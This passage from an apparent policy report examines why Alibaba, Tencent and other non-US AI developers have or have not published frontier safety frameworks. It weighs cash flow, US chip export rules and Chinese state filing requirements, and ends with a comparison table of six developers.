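Alibaba is under more financial pressure than Tencent. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. In the quarter that ended in September 2025, its free cash flow, the money left after running and investing in the business, was about −22 billion yuan, compared with about 58 billion yuan at Tencent. Alibaba was paying for data centres and a price war in fast delivery of food and groceries.

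Neither Tencent nor Alibaba has published a safety framework, even though Tencent has more cash to spare, so a shortage of cash is probably not the main obstacle. This fits the idea that publishing costs too little for cash to matter much. Cash is more likely to affect testing, because Tencent could easily pay for an evaluation team, whereas Alibaba's AI teams compete with its delivery business for money.

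For both companies, computing power may be scarcer than cash. American rules require a licence for advanced chips that go to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are used. In November 2023, Alibaba cancelled a plan to list its cloud business separately, blaming uncertainty over these controls. This kept the cloud business, its main AI developer, fully inside the group, where outside investors could not demand separate reports on its risks.

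Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a start-up Singer describes as sponsored by Alibaba, expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

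Longer gaps between models would leave more time for safety tests, but a developer with too few processors has to choose between testing a finished model, training the next one and serving paying customers. Because of the rule, each hour of testing means giving up more of this other work, even for a company with as much cash as Tencent. A developer that has fallen behind is also under more pressure to release a model as soon as it is ready.

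The rule offers Alibaba and Tencent no reward for safety. G42 could hope that a good reputation in Washington would help it get chips, but the main objection to a Chinese company is its nationality, which a safety framework cannot change.

### Can state rules replace a voluntary framework?

A Chinese developer could reasonably argue that it doesn't need a voluntary framework because the state already decides what is safe. The regulator requires filing for every public service, including those of companies that would never sign a pledge, and can act before launch. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has neither power. The Chinese authorities can also impose heavy penalties. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position, months after stopping its affiliate Ant Group's share sale.

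Companies may also have good reasons not to set their own red lines. Earlier Chinese industry pledges turned into regulation, so a limit that Alibaba proposed could later become mandatory. Proposing one might also suggest to officials that Alibaba's models were more dangerous than anyone had thought.

A company that waits for instructions does not act on the risks it understands best. The regulator does not train frontier models and will usually learn about a new capability later than the developer. If an unreleased Alibaba model could help with a biological weapon, the tests required for filing might not reveal it. Someone inside the company would have to decide to look, report the result and delay the release. Unlike the current rules, a safety framework sets out those duties in advance.

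The Chinese government also wants AI adopted quickly. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 70% use of AI agents and similar products by 2027. Officials who have to meet that target may not welcome a company that holds back a model when no rule requires it to.

State rules can therefore replace voluntary frameworks for the risks they test, and probably work better than a pledge without penalties. They do not yet replace voluntary frameworks for severe risks. China could close much of that gap by adding tests of dangerous capabilities to its filing standard, and Alibaba and Tencent would almost certainly comply. But their compliance would be little evidence of what they would do in areas the state does not regulate.

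### The six developers compared

Strong influence over a developer led to a safety framework only when someone used that influence to ask for one. The Indian and Chinese governments have at least as much power over their countries' groups as the US government has over G42, but they have used it for other purposes. Comparing G42 with the Technology Innovation Institute suggests that foreign investors and customers also matter, though two developers are too few to be sure. Money explains little of the difference in whether groups published frameworks, since Tencent and Tata could both easily afford to write one.

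| Developer | Controlling owner | Regulator's lever | Cash position | Level of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Abu Dhabi companies under Sheikh Tahnoon | United States: chip access, up for renewal in April 2027 | Rich backers; sought billions more in 2026 | Signed and published; implementation partly documented |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi's government | Abu Dhabi: public funding | State-funded | Signed; no framework by December 2025 |
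| Reliance | Ambani family | India: telecom licences, spectrum and computing contracts | Strong; planned a Jio share sale | Not signed; no framework in METR's index |
| Tata | Charitable trusts, through Tata Sons | India: chip-factory subsidy and computing contracts | Strong | Not signed; no framework in METR's index |
| Alibaba | Partnership of senior managers | China: filing and fines; United States: chip access | Negative free cash flow in late 2025 | Signed only the Chinese pledge; no framework |
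| Tencent | Founder-led; Prosus is the largest shareholder | China: filing and fines; United States: chip access | Strongly positive free cash flow in late 2025 | Did not sign in Seoul; no framework in METR's index |
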